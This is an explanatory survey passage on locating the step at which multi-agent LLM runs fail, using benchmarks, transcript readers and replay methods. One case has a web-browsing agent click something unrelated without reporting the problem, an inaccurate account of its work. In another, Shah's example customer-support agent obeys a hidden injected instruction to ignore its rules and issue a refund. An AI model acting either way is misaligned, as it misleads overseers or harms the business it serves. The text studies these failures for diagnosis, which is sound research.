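*AgenTracer* trains an 8-billion-parameter model on failures with known causes, obtained by replaying failed runs with changes or by inserting errors into runs. The table shows how often each method picks exactly the right step.

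| Method | Who&When, short runs | Who&When, long runs | Who&When Pro, text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 16% | 6% | 26% |
| AgenTracer | 37% | 21% | not tested |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, prompted | 52% | 36% | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.8, prompted | 46% | 39% | not tested |
| DeFA | 53% for short and long runs together | | 80% |
| SOAP | 48% | 34% | not tested |
| ReCast | 45% | 33% | 91% |

The last column refers to *Who&When Pro* (2026), a newer and much larger benchmark of 12,326 failed runs involving text and other media. Its developers replay a successful opening exactly and then insert an error, so they know where the failure began without asking annotators.

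Scores are much higher on Who&When Pro than on Who&When. When the model GLM-5.2 read each transcript in one pass, it found the right step in 18% of the Who&When runs and 70% of the 300 Who&When Pro runs that Deng and colleagues selected. Inserted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, and a random choice is right more often because there are fewer steps to choose from. ReCast reached 91% after training on other runs from the same benchmark, so it may partly have learned what an inserted error looks like. Scores from different papers are hard to compare. One-pass reading scored 68% to 72% on Who&When Pro in *DeFA* but 21% to 33% in *ReCast*, which used different models and a different selection of runs.

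Zheng and colleagues argue that small models hold more information about the decisive step than their answers show. A 7-billion-parameter model correctly identified the step in at most 14% of the short runs when prompted, but a simple classifier that used its activations did so in 48%. Part of this gap may come from what the classifier learned from labelled benchmark runs, which the prompted model did not have.

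### Runs with more than one answer

The annotators of Who&When often had trouble agreeing. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, reviewed 29 of its runs and considered the label uncertain in 14. In nine of these, the agents had given up on one plan and tried another, sometimes several times, and each attempt had its own mistake. In five, two agents shared the blame. In one case, a coordinating agent told the web-browsing agent to click on a control that didn't exist, and the web-browsing agent clicked on something unrelated without reporting the problem. In seven, Ma and colleagues found no clear error at the labelled step. (Some runs had more than one of these problems.)

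GPT-5 agreed with the label in 53% of the runs whose labels were certain and 7% of those whose labels were uncertain. No method can be expected to score close to 100% on such a benchmark, and a low score may partly reflect bad labels. To find out which label is right, someone has to change the step and see what happens, because reading the transcript more carefully can't settle it.

### Redrawing one step

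Causal Agent Replay, which Shah published in June 2026, does this by repeating a single decision. It works much like the resampling of sentences in a chain of thought:

1. Choose a step k, and keep every earlier step exactly as it was.
2. Give the agent the same instructions, tools and message history that it had at step k, and let it choose an action again.
3. Let the agent continue to the end, making new decisions at every later step.
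4. Repeat this many times, and compare the share of bad outcomes with what happened in the original run.

The tool can also force a particular action, replace the result of a tool call, edit the message history or switch to a different model from step k onwards. Redrawing is the basic test because it changes only the random draw.

Shah's example is a customer-support agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. In the original run, the agent looked up the order, decided to give the refund, issued it and sent a friendly confirmation. Suppose the agent follows the hidden instruction 40% of the time and always carries out what it has decided.

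| Step redrawn | Reruns that end in a refund | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 40% | 60 points |
| Decide to refund | 40% | 60 points |
| Issue the refund | 100% | 0 |
| Write the confirmation | 100% | 0 |

The order lookup was harmless, and the agent does it the same way every time. But rerunning the agent from the lookup also repeats the later decision, which comes out differently 60% of the time. Rerunning from any early step gives the later steps another chance to go right, so the size of the effect can't show where the failure began.

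Shah picks the latest step whose effect is still clearly different from zero and calls it the "point of commitment". Deciding again at a later step no longer prevents the failure. In the table, the point of commitment is the decision to refund.

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing reruns from just before a step with reruns from just after it. The refund rate is 40% both before and after the order lookup, but it rises from 40% before the decision to 100% after it.

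The point of commitment can also differ from the decisive error in Who&When, which is the earliest step that could have saved the run. Suppose an agent misreads a number at step 3, and a review at step 20 catches such mistakes 30% of the time. If the review misses the mistake, redrawing step 20 rescues 30% of the runs, so the rule picks the review. A developer might well want to improve the review, but the misreading came first. If the review catches only 5% of mistakes, about one of 20 reruns will succeed, too few to rule out an effect of zero. The rule may then pick step 3 instead, so the result depends on the number of reruns.

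Redrawing also misses mistakes that the agent makes every time. If the agent always misreads the number, all the reruns at step 3 fail and the step appears to have no effect. Likewise, RUDDER gave an agent no credit for taking the key when the agent was certain to take it. To find such a mistake, the developer would have to force the correct action.

### Sharing a joint failure

Some failures require two mistakes. Shah tested this case with an artificial three-step process in which the outcome is bad only if the first two steps both go wrong, and the third step has no effect. The expected total effect was 0.91, which implies that each step goes wrong 30% of the time when redrawn, since 1 − 0.3² = 0.91.

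Redrawing only the second step leaves the first mistake in place, so 30% of the outcomes are still bad and the effect is 0.70. Redrawing the first step also redraws the second, which reduces bad outcomes to 9% and gives an effect of 0.91. The two effects add up to 1.61, far more than the total of 1 to be explained.

Causal Agent Replay therefore also estimates Shapley values, which average each step's added contribution over all the orders in which the steps could be included. Including a step here means keeping its original action, and leaving it out means redrawing it. With neither mistake kept, the chance of a bad outcome is 0.09. It is 0.3 with one kept and 1 with both. Each step's exact share is therefore

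½(0.3 − 0.09) + ½(1 − 0.3) = 0.455.

Shah estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two relevant steps and about 0 for the irrelevant one. The same calculation gave the key and the door 0.375 each, but in that example the chance for each step was 50%.

For a real agent, some combinations may make little sense. If the software keeps a later action but redraws an earlier one, it may have to issue a refund for an order the agent never looked up. SHAP has the same problem when it combines feature values that never occur together. The number of combinations also doubles with each extra step, so Shah samples them within a fixed budget.

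The evidence for Causal Agent Replay comes only from two artificial processes like this one, in which Shah had set the right answer in advance. These tests show that the calculations work, but not how well the method finds mistakes in real agents, whose later steps depend on earlier ones in ways that nobody has written down.

### Repairing the suspected step

DoVer, built by Ma and colleagues, has been through harder tests. A language model reads the transcript, splits it wherever the agents made a new plan, and suggests a mistake in each part. DoVer then edits the plan or instruction at that point, restores the saved state, and runs the agents from there, three times for each edit.

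The edits turned failure into success in 18% of attempts on two sets of difficult tasks, 28% on an easier set and 49% on school-level maths problems. For comparison, Ma and colleagues had a model criticise and revise the final answer, or had the agents continue for one more round with feedback. Neither approach fixed any of 26 failed runs from one of the difficult sets.

In 58% and 67% of the tests on the two difficult sets, the edit failed without showing whether the suspected step was to blame, usually because the agents did not carry out the new instruction. In one test, DoVer told the web-browsing agent to jump to the bottom of an article, but the agent could scroll only one page at a time. After Ma and colleagues added a tool for this and improved the handling of PDF files, three of the inconclusive cases became solvable.

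Even a successful edit doesn't prove that the edited step caused the failure. The new instruction may contain a hint that makes up for a mistake somewhere else, and an agent that behaves partly at random may succeed on a second try without any edit. *REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses similar repairs to improve the diagnosis. It inserts a correction for the suspected step, reruns the agent and uses any change in the outcome as evidence when choosing the final diagnosis. It also tests irrelevant messages and corrections at the wrong step, which helps to separate the effect of the diagnosis from the effect of trying again. On all four of its benchmarks, REFLECT located errors more accurately than other methods that used the same model.

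### The case for rerunning the agent

In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (November 2026) argue that tests of this kind should be the norm. In their view, anyone who claims that an agent failed because of something in its history should restore the agent to a point in the middle of the run, change only that part of the history, and let it continue. Otherwise, they say, a label can't distinguish a cause of the failure from something that merely happened alongside it. For example, one study that sorted agent failures into types found that poor checking of results was also common in successful runs.

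They give an example from their own analysis of a safety benchmark in which agents encounter malicious instructions. About 85% of the benchmark's tasks delivered the instructions in responses from online services, and about 85% of the unsafe actions followed instructions delivered that way. The high share of unsafe actions is therefore not, by itself, evidence that agents trust these responses too much. After adjustment for the type of task and attack, the odds of an unsafe action were 1.15 times as high for instructions in these responses as for instructions in local files, with a 95% interval from 0.63 to 2.02, so the analysis couldn't establish a difference in either direction.

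Pakhomov and Nijkamp list four ways to change a history:

- correct its errors, as if they had never happened;
- keep the same words but attribute them to someone else;
- replace it with harmless text of the same length;
- insert an error that wasn't there.

Researchers have used all four. Sinha and colleagues, for instance, inserted wrong answers into a model's history to test whether errors lead to more errors. In another study, models corrected a wrong claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it was moved from their own reasoning to another source, such as the user or a tool.

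### Changing the history or changing the world

All four changes alter what the agent reads but not the rest of its environment. Suppose an agent deletes the wrong file at step 10 and fails at step 60. If a researcher removes the deletion from the history and restarts the agent at step 50, the file is still missing. The agent then reads a history in which the file exists while working in a folder without it, which could never happen in practice.

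Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe the result of such a test as a direct effect of what the agent is shown, given the state of the world. Editing only the history is like telling the agent in the building that it has the key without giving it the key. To measure the total effect of the deletion, the researcher has to either restart before step 10 or edit the history and restore the file.

Jin, Tung and colleagues (2026), in *ChainSWE*, changed the world. They collected 304 real bugs from 54 Python projects and arranged them in 100 chains, mostly of three, in which later fixes touch the same code as earlier ones. Seven models worked on the chains under three conditions:

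| Starting point for each bug | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| Code in which the earlier bugs have their correct, human-written fixes | 58.9% |
| Code that the agent left behind, with a new conversation | 36.5% |
| Code that the agent left behind, with the earlier conversation kept | 36.9% |

Keeping the conversation hardly helped on average, although it did help GPT-5.5, the best of the seven models. Later bugs were no harder in themselves. GPT-5.5 fixed 61% of the first bugs, 70% of the second and 76% of the third when it started from correct code, but 63%, 41% and 28% when it started from its own.

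Jin and colleagues examined failures on later bugs in one of their set-ups. In 48% of these failures, the same agent had succeeded when it started from correct code, usually because an earlier fix had done too little. In one project, the human fix changed five files, but the agent changed only the two named in the bug report. The agent then made the right change for a later bug, but a test still failed because the rest of the earlier fix was missing. Testing each fix by itself would not have revealed this problem, much as testing a simulator's one-step accuracy does not reveal how errors build up.

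The 48% probably overestimates inherited damage somewhat, because the same agent may fix a bug on one attempt and fail on another by chance. Jin and colleagues also kept only chains in which a different model could fix more than half of the bugs from correct code, and they acknowledge that some later tests depend on details that no agent could have inferred from the earlier bug reports. Because the comparison replaces all the earlier fixes at once, it shows that inherited code matters but not which fix caused the damage. To find that fix, a researcher would have to replace them one at a time.

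### Checking that the copy matches the original

All these experiments assume that the restored agent is in the same state as the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this with an agent benchmark in which tools sometimes fail at random. To keep the test simple, they replaced the language model with a fixed script. They saved 24 states partway through runs, restored each one, and compared what happened next with the original run.

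The saved and restored states matched on the usual check, which compares digital fingerprints of the data. But the restored runs diverged from the originals for 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and for 20 of the 24 when tools failed 20% of the time.

The cause was the random number generator. A computer takes its "random" numbers from a fixed sequence that depends on a starting value. The original run had already used part of this sequence when Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved its state. The restored run started the sequence over, so its tools failed at different moments. When they also saved and restored the position in the sequence, all 24 restored runs matched the originals at both failure rates.

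Comparing restored copies with each other would not have revealed the problem. The five copies of each state agreed in all 24 cases because they all restarted from the same wrong position, so they amounted to only one independent rerun.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that researchers publish a replay certificate, the measured rate at which restored runs agree with the original when nothing has been changed. They found no such measurement in DoVer, REFLECT, Who&When Pro or Causal Agent Replay, although Shah recommends reporting how often replayed actions match.

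How closely a replay must match the original run depends on the question. The replay must be exact if a researcher wants to know what would have happened in that particular run with the same luck. The counterfactuals for individual sepsis patients likewise kept each patient's inferred noise. To learn how a change affects the outcome on average, a researcher can compare many restored runs with and without the change, and the restored runs only need to behave like the original statistically.

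Exact replay may be impossible with a commercial model. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp repeated requests to such a model with the same seed, none of the four responses matched the original. A model running on a system they controlled reproduced all 34 of its responses.

The practical importance of this divergence is still unclear. The script kept trying each tool until it worked, so the final grade was the same in every restored run. The divergence therefore did no harm in this test, but a check of final outcomes would have missed it. Nobody has yet measured how much it would change the behaviour of an agent controlled by a language model.

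### When reading may be enough

Reruns can be expensive. In *ChainSWE*, GPT-5.5 used about $2 of computing per bug. Rerunning a 50-step attempt 20 times from every step takes 1,000 reruns. Each rerun is on average half as long as a full attempt and costs about $1, so explaining one failure would cost about $1,000. Reading the transcript costs a small fraction of that.

A transcript reader can save most of this money even if it only narrows the error down to a few steps. DeFA came within three steps of the labelled error in about 70% of the Who&When runs. On one part of another benchmark, ReCast's five highest-ranked steps included the labelled error 78% of the time. A developer could rerun only those five, which would cost about $100 in the example. DoVer and REFLECT already read the transcript first and then test.

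The diagnoses can also be useful without proof that they are correct. Deng and colleagues gave DeFA's feedback to a system that writes advice for agents based on their past runs. Accuracy on later tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than when the system used its own analysis. If advice improves an agent, it may not matter much whether each diagnosis behind it was correct.

A judge can also investigate a failure without rerunning the agent. *Verifying the Verifiers* describes a judge that can run code and tests in an isolated copy of the software. Its best version agreed with human labels almost as well as humans agreed with each other (0.83 compared with 0.93, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). But the benefit of running code depended on which model was the judge, and weaker models too often attributed the agent's failure to the task.

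Pakhomov and Nijkamp would accept a transcript reader as evidence if researchers had checked it against reruns on a representative set of cases and reported how often it was wrong. Agreement with human annotators doesn't meet that standard, because the annotators also only read the transcripts. Who&When Pro comes closer, but researchers would have to show that its inserted errors resemble the ones agents make on their own.

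### Actions that cannot be undone

Sometimes an agent can't be rerun safely. If it has sent an email, paid a refund or deleted a customer's only copy of a file, restoring its message history doesn't reverse the action, and 20 reruns might send 20 more emails. Shah doesn't cover tools with such side effects and uses mock tools that return prepared results.

Imitations work well when the result is predictable, such as confirmation that an email was sent, but less well when the rest of the run depends on how someone replies. A developer can have a language model play the customer, but the rerun shows what would have happened with the imitation customer, not the real one. The learned models of sepsis patients had the same weakness.

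This makes it hard to check transcript readers where developers need them most. Researchers can compare the readers with reruns for agents in isolated test environments, but then have to assume that the readers are just as accurate for agents that deal with real customers.

Developers also have to prepare for reruns before a failure occurs. The published Who&When transcripts contain only the agents' messages, which are not enough to restore a browser or a file system. Ma and colleagues therefore had to run the tasks again and collect new failures, saving the state at every step.
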